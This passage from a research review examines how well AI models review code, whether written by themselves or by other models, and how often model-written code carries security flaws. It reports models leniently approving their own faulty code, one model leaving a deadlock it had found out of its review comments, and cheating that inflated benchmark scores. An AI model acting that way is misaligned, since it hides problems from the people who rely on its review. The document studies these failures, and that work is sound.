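The advantage of the new session over a single same-session review fell to 1.5 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.26). The original *p*-value of 0.008 came from the first run alone, the only run in which the new session ranked first. The new session still did better than a second review in the original session (*p* = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), so a team that wants a second review has some reason to run it in a new session.

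Recall is the better measure of leniency, because a reviewer that is lenient toward its own work should miss more errors. The original session instead found slightly more errors than the new one. The original session also made more comments that matched no seeded error. Song counted all such comments as wrong, though some may have described real defects other than the seeded ones.

However, the experiment wasn't a clean test of the conversation's effect. Only the original session contained the request. Many of the new-session reviews were in English, and the scoring program may have given them too little credit because it compared findings with reference descriptions in Korean. There is also no record of the exact prompts used for the same-session reviews.

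The origin of Song's errors may also have hidden the bias. Khullar and colleagues found much less leniency toward code that the reviewer hadn't written. Song's errors were changes made to the model's text after it was written, so the session contained no earlier reasoning from the model that supported them.

In the October study, which also covers reviewers from other developers, Song compared the errors found by new-session and same-session reviews. When a new-session review was paired with a same-session review, an average of 59.9% of the errors found by either were found by both. The figure was 52.2% for two new-session reviews and 61.8% for two same-session reviews. Changing the session therefore changed which errors were found no more than running the review again did.

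Without seeing the request, a reviewer would have no reason to object to the shop's `>=`. Giving the reviewer the request didn't help in Song's experiment, but many of the seeded errors were wrong facts or contradictions that a reader could find without it.

### Do models favor their own style?

Khullar and colleagues found that models reviewed their own patches more leniently than another model's, even when the conversation presented both as the reviewer's earlier reply. They conclude that models recognize their own answers in some way. But Khullar explained in the LessWrong discussion that in new sessions, models were hardly more lenient toward their own patches than toward those of other models. If recognition plays a part, it seems to matter mainly when the conversation also presents the code as the model's own.

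The idea that models favor their own text because they recognize it goes back to the 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The paper reported that the better a model became at recognizing its own text through fine-tuning (further training on examples), the more it preferred that text. But fine-tuning can create an ability that a model would not otherwise use, so later studies looked at models without this fine-tuning.

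In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models in August on recognizing their own summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and code. Models tended to identify the text they judged better as their own. They were less accurate when the candidate texts appeared as their own earlier replies than when the texts appeared in the user's message. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest leniency in the earlier-reply format, so the leniency probably doesn't depend on models correctly recognizing their own text, though familiarity with the text might still influence the rating.

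In September, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) studied code alone in *Style, Not Self*. DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 solved short Python tasks and were then asked whether a given solution was their own. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of its own solutions that a model claimed and the share of other models' solutions that it didn't claim. A model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 50%. The five models scored between 49% and 58% on three benchmarks. GPT-5 never claimed a solution in 1,668 attempts.

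Models sometimes appeared to identify their own code better when they chose between two solutions. GPT-5 picked its own over Grok's 82% of the time, but always picking the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. Claude Haiku chose correctly against GPT-5 in only 31.5% of cases, because it tended to pick GPT-5's longer solutions. Most of the models seemed to identify the longer, better documented program as their own.

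Barkhordar and Thapa then removed these surface features by deleting comments, type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) and docstrings (short descriptions at the top of a function), and by giving local variables neutral names. The programs still passed the same tests, but GPT-5's accuracy at telling its own code from Grok's fell to 45%. A trained classifier could still tell the two models' code apart 94% of the time, so the code still contained evidence of which model wrote it that GPT-5 wasn't using.

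In the experiment closest to a code review, models chose the better of two solutions without being told which model had written each. Self-preference was clear only when Claude Haiku compared its own solutions with DeepSeek's. Claude chose its own solution 75.2% of the time, while Gemini, as a neutral judge of the same pairs, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. This 11.8-point difference had little to do with correctness, since a similar effect appeared when both solutions passed or both failed. After the researchers removed the surface features, the difference fell to −1.1 points.

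Claude also tended to pick the documented solution when it judged solutions from two other models, which suggests a preference for documentation more than for its own work. A model with this preference could still favor its own code over a terser program. But the judges in this study compared solutions rather than looking for faults, and a preference between two programs may have little effect on whether a model detects a mistaken `>=` in one of them. Most of the judges were also small or fast models, and the programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines.

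Apparent favoritism can also come from a lack of ability. A judge that can't solve a problem may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't detect the error, and it might prefer the same answer from any other source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* corrects for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. After the correction, only 51% of the earlier self-preference findings the paper re-examined remained statistically significant.

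### Faults that remain in a new session

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, examined faults that the reviewing models had made themselves. In May, eleven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. The same line can give different results in the two versions. For example, `5/2` gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. If a model copies that line unchanged, the translated program runs without an error message but returns a different number.

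Each model then judged its own translations in a separate call. It saw the old and new programs but not the conversation that produced the translation, and nothing in the prompt identified it as the author. Among the programs designed to contain such traps, 262 translations changed the program's behavior, and the models approved 83 of them (31.7%).

Six of the eleven models approved none of their faulty translations, while the other five approved between 21% and 100%. Approving none doesn't show that a model is a good reviewer, because a model that rejected every translation would do the same. The models' error rates in translation didn't predict how often they approved their own faulty translations. The model with the most faulty translations approved none of them, and the model that approved all of its faulty translations had an error rate close to the average.

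Some of the mistaken reviews included a fact that contradicted their conclusion. In one, the model correctly explained that the division operator works differently in the two versions of Python, then concluded that the program's behavior was unchanged because the operator was the same. Running the new program on 5 and 2 would have shown the error.

The 31.7% depends on a strict definition of a fault. Reddy and colleagues counted a translation as faulty if it returned 2.0 where the original returned 2, since changing a whole number to a decimal can break other code. When they ignored such differences, the share of this group counted as faulty fell from 39.7% to about 26.7%. Some of the approvals therefore concerned changes that many users would never notice.

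Each review took place in a separate call, so the study can't show whether the models would have approved even more faults in the original conversation. But it does show that a model can still approve faults in its own code without access to that conversation. The models tended to fail on the same programs, and at least eight of the eleven failed on a small group of division problems under every prompt the researchers tried.

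Of the three causes of leniency, the conversation has the best support, because Khullar and colleagues changed it while keeping the patch the same. It is less certain how much a new session improves an ordinary code review, given Song's recomputed results. The evidence that models favor their own style in code is weaker, and most of it disappears when comments and docstrings are removed.

None of these studies shows that starting a new session fills a gap in the model's knowledge. Sion and April's verifier, working in a new session, caught faults that the builder's tests had missed, but the builder had written correct code at those points, so the model already knew what the code should do.

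## Experiments on review by a different model

A model that reviews its own code in a new session doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it has the same training as when it wrote the code. A different model might know what the author model doesn't, or at least make different mistakes. Itamar Friedman argued for using a different model as the reviewer in *AI monocultures* (August 2026). A single disease can wipe out a field planted with one crop, and Friedman thinks a company that uses one model both to write and to review code runs the same risk, because the reviewer has the same blind spots as the writer. Friedman also points to finance, where the person who starts a payment isn't allowed to approve it.

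Friedman runs Qodo, which sells AI review tools. He concedes that using a different vendor doesn't solve the problem if both models learned from the same data, and he wants a reviewer with different training data, built for scrutiny. Qodo's *Why AI Self-Review Fails* argues instead that a separate review tool is independent even when it runs on the same model as the coding tool, because it sees more of the code base. The two arguments differ on whether the model matters, but both support buying a separate review tool.

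The Qodo post also cites a 2025 study in which language models preferred text by other models to text by people, and adds that this bias grows when a model reviews its own output. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed that study's results, which covered products, research papers and films, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

If a second model helps, the reason may simply be that it is a better reviewer. In the escape formula, a better reviewer lowers the average miss rate, E[*m*], while a reviewer with different weak spots lowers the covariance, Cov(*f*, *m*). In the earlier example with 1,000 requirements, halving the check's miss rate on every requirement would cut the escaped faults from about 36 to 18. The boundary specialist cut them to about 8 without a lower average miss rate.

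An experiment that changes the reviewer and counts the missed faults can't show which of these explanations is right, but a team needs to know that to choose a reviewer. If only the reviewer's ability matters, the team should use its best reviewer on everything, including code that the same model wrote. If using a different model from the one that wrote the code matters enough, a somewhat weaker outside model could be the better check.

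### One pair of models, two answers

In July 2026, two studies tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in every combination of writer and reviewer. *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) measured how many serious faults each model found in real pull requests. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had the reviewer correct solutions to programming-contest problems and measured how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

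| Writer | Reviewer | Serious faults found (Caridad) | Problems solved after review (Xiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 53.7% | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT | GPT | 50.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT | Claude | 62.0% | 89.7% |

A simple calculation removes the effect of overall ability from these figures. Let *R*(*w*, *r*) be the result when model *w* writes and model *r* reviews. The advantage of cross-model review is

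*D* = ½[*R*(A, B) + *R*(B, A)] − ½[*R*(A, A) + *R*(B, B)]

Each model writes once and reviews once in each pair of brackets. If one model is a better reviewer of all code, or writes code that is easier to check, that advantage appears on both sides and cancels. This works as long as the advantages are additive.

*D* is 8.9 percentage points in favor of cross-model review in Caridad's figures and −1.7 points in Xiang and colleagues' figures. The second difference is two problems out of 116, which is too small to mean anything. Taken at face value, the pull request results support Friedman, and the contest problem results support the view that only ability matters.

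### Faults in real pull requests

Caridad works for Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer. He collected 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each company's built-in review command three times on each pull request. A language model matched the comments against a list of known bugs. Caridad identified which agent wrote each pull request from traces such as a credit line in the commit or the prefix `codex/` in the branch name. The prefix shows the tool but not the model version, so in some of the same-model reviews, the reviewer may have been a different version of the company's model from the one that wrote the code.

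Caridad used the tone of developers' replies, their votes on comments, and the later history of the code to identify about 1,500 comments that pointed to verified bugs. Like GitHub's ReviewBench, the resulting list of bugs leaves out any that every reviewer missed, so the study can't measure these shared misses, which a second model wouldn't catch either.

The whole cross-model advantage could also have come from developers reviewing their code with Claude before opening the pull request, as someone who writes code with Claude may well do. The faults Claude can find would then have been fixed before Caridad ran the reviews, just as rerunning the same tests finds little after a repair loop. GPT-5.5 would find more of the remaining faults even if Claude had no particular trouble spotting faults in its own code. Caridad doesn't report how often developers did this. A team that already reviews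 its code with Claude would still gain from using a second model, but the gain would come from not repeating the same review.

Caridad's explanation is that a model tends to miss the types of bug it tends to write. Missing behavior and wrong data made up 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's pull requests and 24.2% in Codex's. GPT-5.5 found 69.0% of bugs of these types, and Claude found 63.3%. Codex's pull requests had more error-handling bugs, which Claude was better at finding. The pattern holds for six of the eight types of bug in the study. The exceptions, broken builds and mismatched interfaces, were more common in Codex's code, but GPT-5.5 was better at finding them.

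However, the differences are far too small to explain the main result. If each reviewer found each type of bug at its published average rate for that type, whoever wrote the code, the mix of types in Claude's pull requests would give GPT-5.5 an advantage of about 0.5 points, and the mix in Codex's would give Claude about 0.6. The actual advantages were 6.3 and 11.5 points. This estimate is rough because the published mix covers all the bugs, while the recall figures cover only the serious ones. Either the models are more likely to miss their own bugs within each type, or something else explains the result, such as earlier reviews by the same model.

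GPT-5.5 also needed different instructions. At first it posted one or two comments per review, while Claude posted seven or eight, and its recall was very low. Its recall recovered when Caridad told it to aim for 7 to 10 comments. In one review, GPT-5.5 identified a deadlock (two operations that each wait for the other to finish) in its reasoning but left it out of its comments. With extra guidance, it reported the deadlock. Caridad blames OpenAI's default instructions for the review command, which push the model to report little.

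So a model may have detected a bug that its review doesn't mention. Caridad doesn't say which instructions produced the published figures, and he reports recall without precision, so readers can't tell how many false alarms came with the extra comments. Greptile has since built a feature, still experimental, that sends Claude's code to GPT for review and GPT's code to Claude. The company so has a commercial interest in the result, though it sells reviews by both models and gains nothing from favoring one.

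### When the reviewer rewrites the program

Xiang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. They chose problems published after both models' training data ended. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original draft or a corrected one.

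Without review, GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of the problems. Claude's review raised this to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts also raised it, to 84.5%. Of the 18.1 points gained with Claude as the reviewer, GPT-5.5 could therefore get 12.9 by checking its own work, which leaves about 5 points for the change of model. Claude solved 91.4% without review and the same share after reviewing itself, but only 82.8% after review by GPT-5.5. Counting the drafts that each reviewer fixed and broke explains that drop:

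| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed as many of Claude's faulty drafts as Claude did. The loss came from the 13 correct drafts that it broke. In one case it replaced the sorted list in a working solution with a different data structure, and the new program failed. The instructions didn't require the reviewer to decide whether the draft needed changing before writing the final program, which may have encouraged rewriting. In an ordinary code review, these mistakes would have been false alarms that the author could reject, so the 8.6-point loss probably overstates the harm.

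Some of the fixes didn't change the program itself. In one of the three that the paper describes, Claude only removed code fences, the marks that set code apart from text in a chat, so that the grading software could read GPT-5.5's solution. The paper doesn't report how many of the 47 fixes to GPT-5.5's drafts were of this kind. If many were, they would help explain why GPT-5.5 gained so much from reviewing itself, since any reviewer that returns the code without fences fixes the problem. They would explain less of the 5-point difference between the two reviewers, because both could do this. The researchers have released the raw outputs, so others could count these cases.

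Claude reviewed both models' drafts better than GPT-5.5 did, by 8.6 points on Claude's drafts and 5.2 points on GPT-5.5's. We would expect this if only the reviewer's ability mattered. GPT-5.5 also detected fewer faults than Claude Sonnet 5.5 when each acted as a verifier in Sion and April's experiment. But only ten of Claude's drafts were faulty, so Xiang and colleagues could hardly have detected a benefit from having another model review Claude's code. They acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of who reviews whom because the models' starting scores differed.

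Review was also poor value on these problems. Claude alone cost $0.23 per problem, while a GPT-5.5 draft reviewed by Claude cost $0.44 and did slightly worse. A team with access to both models would have done best to have Claude write the program and skip the review.

### Two reviews of the same text

If a team wants two reviews of every change, it can keep the original model as a reviewer and add an outside one. Song tested this in October 2026 with the same 30 Korean texts and 150 planted errors from the earlier comparison of sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the texts and, according to Song's logs, also planted the errors. The outside reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

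In the main comparison, each review ran in a new session, and the reviewer saw only the text. Song counted an error as found if at least one of the two reviews reported it. One GPT-5.4 review failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers 29 texts.

| Two reviews by | All 30 texts | 29 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | – |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |
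| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | – | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

Song's mixed pair found 14 points more than two Claude reviews (*p* = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), but only 4 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.18). Most of the improvement over two Claude reviews could therefore have come from replacing one of them with a review by a model that found more errors, rather than from mixing models. The results are consistent with either no benefit from mixing or a benefit of about 10 points.

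The models' findings also overlapped more than they would by chance. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they would have found about 96 if their findings had been independent, but they found 85 because some errors were easy for both models and others were hard for both. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The headline figure comes from the first of three runs, in which Claude found 56 errors, compared with 37 in the second and 29 in the third. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pairs' advantage therefore doesn't depend on the first run, but its exact size might.

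On the ten pieces of code, a single review by Claude had a higher F1 than one by any outside model. Claude scored 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions and 37.2% when GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. On the tutorials, every outside reviewer did better than Claude. Ten texts per category is too few to rank the models, but these results don't support the idea that a model is especially bad at reviewing its own code.

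Review by a different model didn't help if that model was weak. When shown the original request, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had only 24.0%, below the 27.1% that Claude scored in the session where it had written the text. By Song's keyword count, 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist. A developer who uses a recent library could get many such comments from a reviewer whose training data is older than the library.

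Song's experiment can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes, because it used planted errors and only one writer. GPT-5.4 may have found more errors because it differs from Claude or because it is better at reviewing any text. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required testing both reviewers on texts by GPT-5.4 too.

### A team that used several reviewers

The evidence from everyday use is weaker. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) describes a software team that sent its code to two to four models at a time between April and June 2026. Of the 154 confirmed issues in 18 reviews, 56.5% were each found by only one model. Stone recommends that teams use two or three models from different companies.

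The figure is hard to interpret because the team never gave the same code to one model twice. In Song's experiment, two reviews by Claude in new sessions shared only about half of their findings, so a second run of the same model would also have found new issues. The list of issues came almost entirely from the models' own findings, so adding a model can only raise the total. One of the reviewers, a Claude model, also helped draft the list.

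Stone also reports that one company's models found an average of 33.6% of the issues and that adding a second company's models raised the average to 57.1%. But these figures count an issue as missed even if the model never reviewed the code containing it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 found 47 of the 100 issues in the code it reviewed, but the calculation uses 47 of 154, or 31%. Part of the apparent gain from adding a second company therefore comes from issues in code that only its models reviewed.

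Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 found a total of 20 issues in the code they both reviewed, with none in common. But Gemini found only 15% of the issues in the code it reviewed, and the team stopped using it. Claude Opus also reviewed code that Claude Opus had written, in new sessions, and found six confirmed issues that no other model reported. Friedman's claim that a model reviewing its own code misses the same faults it missed when writing it is therefore too strong, though it may be true of many faults.

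### Strict and lenient reviewers

Reviewers also differ in how readily they object, so higher recall alone doesn't show that a reviewer is more able. Suppose neither of two reviewers can tell faulty code from correct code, but one rejects 10% of all programs and the other rejects 50%. Replacing the first reviewer with the second raises recall from 10% to 50%.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) found a similar result. Ten models each reviewed 109 faulty programs from every author, each paired with a correct program that the same author wrote for the same request. Four Claude models, two versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty programs. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were much stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

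The study measured how well reviewers told the two apart with Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of faulty programs rejected − share of correct programs rejected

A perfect reviewer has a *J* of 1, and one that decides at random has a *J* of 0, however strict it is. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. In this setting, a team that sent Claude's code to a GPT model would have caught many more faults, but would also have had to deal with objections to about half of its correct code. The reviewers had limited information about the task, so they might do better with access to the whole project. The models are recent, however, and the result shows that switching to another company's model doesn't help much if neither reviewer has what it needs to recognize the fault.

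Strictness could affect the other comparisons too. In Caridad's study, GPT-5.5 became a better reviewer after he told it to comment more, and in the contest experiment it broke many of Claude's correct drafts. The table lists each design's other limitations.

| Study | Writers | Faults | Main obstacle to separating difference from ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caridad | Claude Code and Codex | Reported in real pull requests | Developers may have already fixed what the author model could find |
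| Xiang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Made by the models | Only ten faulty drafts by Claude |
| Song | Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted | No texts by the outside models |
| Stone | One software team | Found by the reviewers | No repeated reviews by one model |
| *BOBA* | Ten models | Made by the models | Hardly any ability to tell faulty code from correct code |

### How to separate difference from ability

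Experiments outside programming have come closer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on mathematics, logic and factual questions. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 50% of all answers and 70% of accepted answers are correct, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked itself.

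The models' abilities could explain part of this. A strong model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking its own answers, but it can raise a weak model's accuracy by much more. Lu and colleagues provide better evidence that the difference between models matters. They compared pairs of models and found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

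In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six small open models answer questions about medical images. The models then judged 20,394 wrong answers in new sessions, without being told which model had written them. Every model checked the wrong answers of every model, including its own. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of how lenient each checker was in general, how convincing each writer's errors were, and whether the checker had written the answer itself.

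All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. After accounting for the other effects, the odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. If a checker would accept another model's wrong answer 60% of the time, it would accept a comparable one of its own 78% to 93% of the time. The models also favored their own correct answers, so some of this is general leniency toward their own work, but on average the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers.

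Nothing guarantees that the effect is as large in code review, where a model can trace a program step by step. A similar experiment with code would need several models to write programs from the same specifications. The researchers would keep the faults that the models made by themselves, before any review or repair, and pair each faulty program with a correct one. Every model would then review every program in a new session, with the same instructions and no mention of the author. New sessions matter because self-attribution bias would otherwise count against the author model alone. The analysis would estimate

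log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = leniency of the reviewer + subtlety of the writer's faults + difficulty of the task + *s* × own

where *p* is the chance that the reviewer misses the fault, and "own" is 1 if the reviewer wrote the program and 0 otherwise. If only ability matters, *s* is zero. If models are blind to their own faults in particular, *s* is positive. The correct programs are there to show whether a reviewer with a low miss rate is perceptive or merely strict. A separate term for models from the same company would test Friedman's point about shared training data.

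The number of models matters more than the number of reviews. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, a standard analysis of thousands of choices by five models seemed to show a highly significant preference for a model's own text. But when the paper compared the real pairing of judges and writers with all 120 possible pairings, the real one didn't stand out. Six models would allow 720 pairings, but two models allow only two, so the smallest possible *p*-value in such a test is 0.5. Studies of two models, such as the July studies, can therefore show how that pair behaves but not whether models in general are bad at reviewing their own code.

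Each model should also review every program at least twice. The researchers could then compare one review from each model with two reviews from the better reviewer, as Song did for Claude's texts, but using code by every writer. They would have to measure reviewing ability directly, because a model's size or price is a poor guide to it. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently did better at code review than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

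A reviewer that crashes can look like one that found nothing. Song's records originally counted 14 failed sessions as reviews without findings. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a pilot with 20 pairs of coding-agent turns, treats a review as trustworthy only if the system can show that the reviewer received all the material and returned a usable answer.

Such an experiment would be affordable. With 100 faulty and 100 correct programs from each of six models, and every model reviewing each program twice, it would take 14,400 reviews. A review cost between $0.12 and $0.25 in the contest experiment, so the reviews would cost roughly $1,700 to $3,600 in total. The main expense would be paying people to decide whether each comment identified the real fault.

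Contest problems are precise, so they mostly reveal mistakes in reasoning. To study shared misreadings, the experiment would also need tasks that depend on a word like "over" in the shop's discount rule, and the researchers should fix the correct answer in advance. If two models both read "over $100" as "$100 or more", each will approve the other's code, and *s* will be zero for that fault even though neither model is a useful check on the other.

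## Studies of security flaws

The tests described so far check that a program does what its specification requires. Many security flaws are behaviors beyond the specification, and these tests rarely check for them.

Suppose an online service has this specification: "A user can open a document by its number." A coding model writes:

```python
def get_document(user, number):
    return documents[number]
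```

Ana owns document 17. A test writer would probably check that she can open it:

```python
def test_owner_can_open_document():
    assert get_document(ana, 17) == "Ana's contract"
```

The test passes, and it runs every line of the function. But Ben can also read Ana's contract by asking for document 17, because the function never checks who owns it. The missing test tries an action that should fail:

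```python
def test_other_user_cannot_open_document():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        get_document(ben, 17)
```

This test passes only if the function refuses Ben's request. Whoever writes it has to know that documents are private, which the specification doesn't mention. Sion and April's document service had a similar gap, and no verifier checked whether an administrator may read every user's documents.

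Coding models often introduce this flaw, which is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write code at seven places where real programs once had the flaw. Of the 126 resulting programs, 124 worked, but only 25 also kept out unauthorized users.

A test can also run the right action and still miss a flaw if it checks only the output. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote a password check for the web framework Django. The function correctly rejected accounts without a usable password, but it did so immediately, making the response measurably faster than for a username that doesn't exist. An attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist.

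### Programs that work and programs that are also secure

The Django example comes from SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*. Each task starts from a flaw that people introduced into an open-source Python project and later fixed. The researchers remove the affected code and ask an agent to write it again from a description of the feature. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks for the old flaw. The flawed code must pass the first set and fail the second, while the fixed code must pass both.

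The main score is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes both sets of tests. A security score alone would be misleading, because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. In 2025, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code more often than any other agent tested, on 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of all tasks.

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has continued testing new models on these tasks. In April, GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor had the best secure score in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), at 24.0%. The September results below come from Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026). Wu and colleagues' LSCBench dates from October and has 450 tasks in seven languages.

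| Tasks | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| SusVibes | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| SusVibes | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| LSCBench | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
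| LSCBench | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| LSCBench | GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| LSCBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| LSCBench | Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

For every model, more than half of the working code still had the flaw. The two newest models' working code was secure about 42% of the time, up from about 30%. Haynes sees this as a large step forward, but Claude Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%. Fable 5.1 solved more tasks securely than Opus 5 because more of its code worked, but its working code was no more likely to be secure.

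The trend since 2025 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Endor Labs corrected some earlier results after finding that scoring errors and cheating had inflated them. It also leaves some tasks out of the score because it doesn't consider them a fair measure of secure coding. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a third benchmark, gave a result in the same range in July, when 23.8% of the best agent's solutions were both correct and secure.

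These rates don't apply to AI-written code in general, because every task asks for code that people had already got wrong once. For most of its tasks, LSCBench also favors flaws whose fixes changed many files and lines. Results are much better on short, self-contained tasks, such as the 119 in CWEval. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and a prompt that stressed security wrote code that was both functional and secure more than 85% of the time on CWEval.

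### Flaws that the specification allows

LSCBench's specifications are meant to contain no hints about security. A review model and five security experts checked every clause and rewrote any that required the flaw or gave away the fix. A program with the flaw therefore satisfies the specification as well as a secure program does. A coding model can introduce the flaw, and a test writer can miss it, even when both read the specification correctly.

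The models did best where ordinary careful programming prevents the flaw. In tasks about memory safety, such as checking that a list isn't empty before reading its first item, 34.3% of the programs were functional and secure. The share was 23.9% for injection flaws, where a program runs text from a user as a command, and 18.3% for access control. It fell to 2.4% for flaws that let an outsider make the server fetch something it shouldn't, and to 0.7% for flaws that reveal private data. Wu and colleagues point out that the defense against these last two types is a policy that the code doesn't contain, such as which addresses a server may contact.

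One task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, asked for a function that follows a link to a file and reads it. The function should have refused files outside the folder for models, but the specification didn't mention this. All six models left out the check, so a user could make the server return its password file.

The models often failed on the same tasks. All six failed to produce a working and secure program for 252 of the 450 tasks (56%). Based on the scores in the table, all six would have failed on about 24% of the tasks if their results had been independent. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded on 62 tasks, compared with about 28 expected by chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that a second model could review the first one's code, because each model solved some tasks that others didn't. But their experiment measured only how the models write code, and a model that would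 have written a secure version may not notice the flaw in another model's code.

An agent's own tests can have the same gap. Kimi K3 had to write a function that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks, and while running them it found and fixed a problem with damaged archives, but none of the checks used a file that an attacker might upload. Kimi K3 left the file parser on its default setting, which creates any object named in the file, and all four of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the parser's safe mode on the same task.

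When the researchers added one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for functional and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. Flaws that reveal data or misdirect the server remained nearly as common. Because asking for security can change scores this much, the SusVibes and LSCBench rows in the table are hard to compare. For SusVibes, Endor Labs tells its agents to follow security best practices, while the main LSCBench runs don't mention security.

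Al Mamun and Uddin tried to supply the missing knowledge from the CWE catalogue. Their system, SecGent, finds the five entries most relevant to a task, then has a model write one functional test and one security test before any code exists. Finding the right entry is difficult because a specification describes a feature rather than the mistakes the catalogue lists. Searching with the specification alone put the right entry in the top five for 47.1% of the tasks. This rose to 89.1% when a model first described how the code might go wrong, the search used that description, and a model ranked the results.

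SecGent with Sonnet 5.5 produced code that was both functional and secure 92.1% of the time. The catalogue entries may have improved security more than the tests did, because the coding model also saw the entries, and the rounds of testing and repair mostly restored lost functionality. A catalogue can suggest that `get_document` needs an ownership check, but the people who run the service still have to supply the rule on administrators.

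### Models reviewing their own vulnerable code

Haynes estimates that having engineers read Fable 5.1's 156 working patches, at half an hour each, would cost about $7,800. The run that produced the patches cost $672. An AI reviewer would be far cheaper than engineers, so it matters how many of the 89 insecure patches it would catch.

Two papers differ on how well they expect models to find security flaws in AI-generated code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) argues that models increasingly find exploitable flaws in human-written code and should do as well on generated code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) favors replacing human reviewers with agents, but concedes that a reviewer may miss the type of flaw that its own model family tends to write. It recommends using models specialized in security for the final check.

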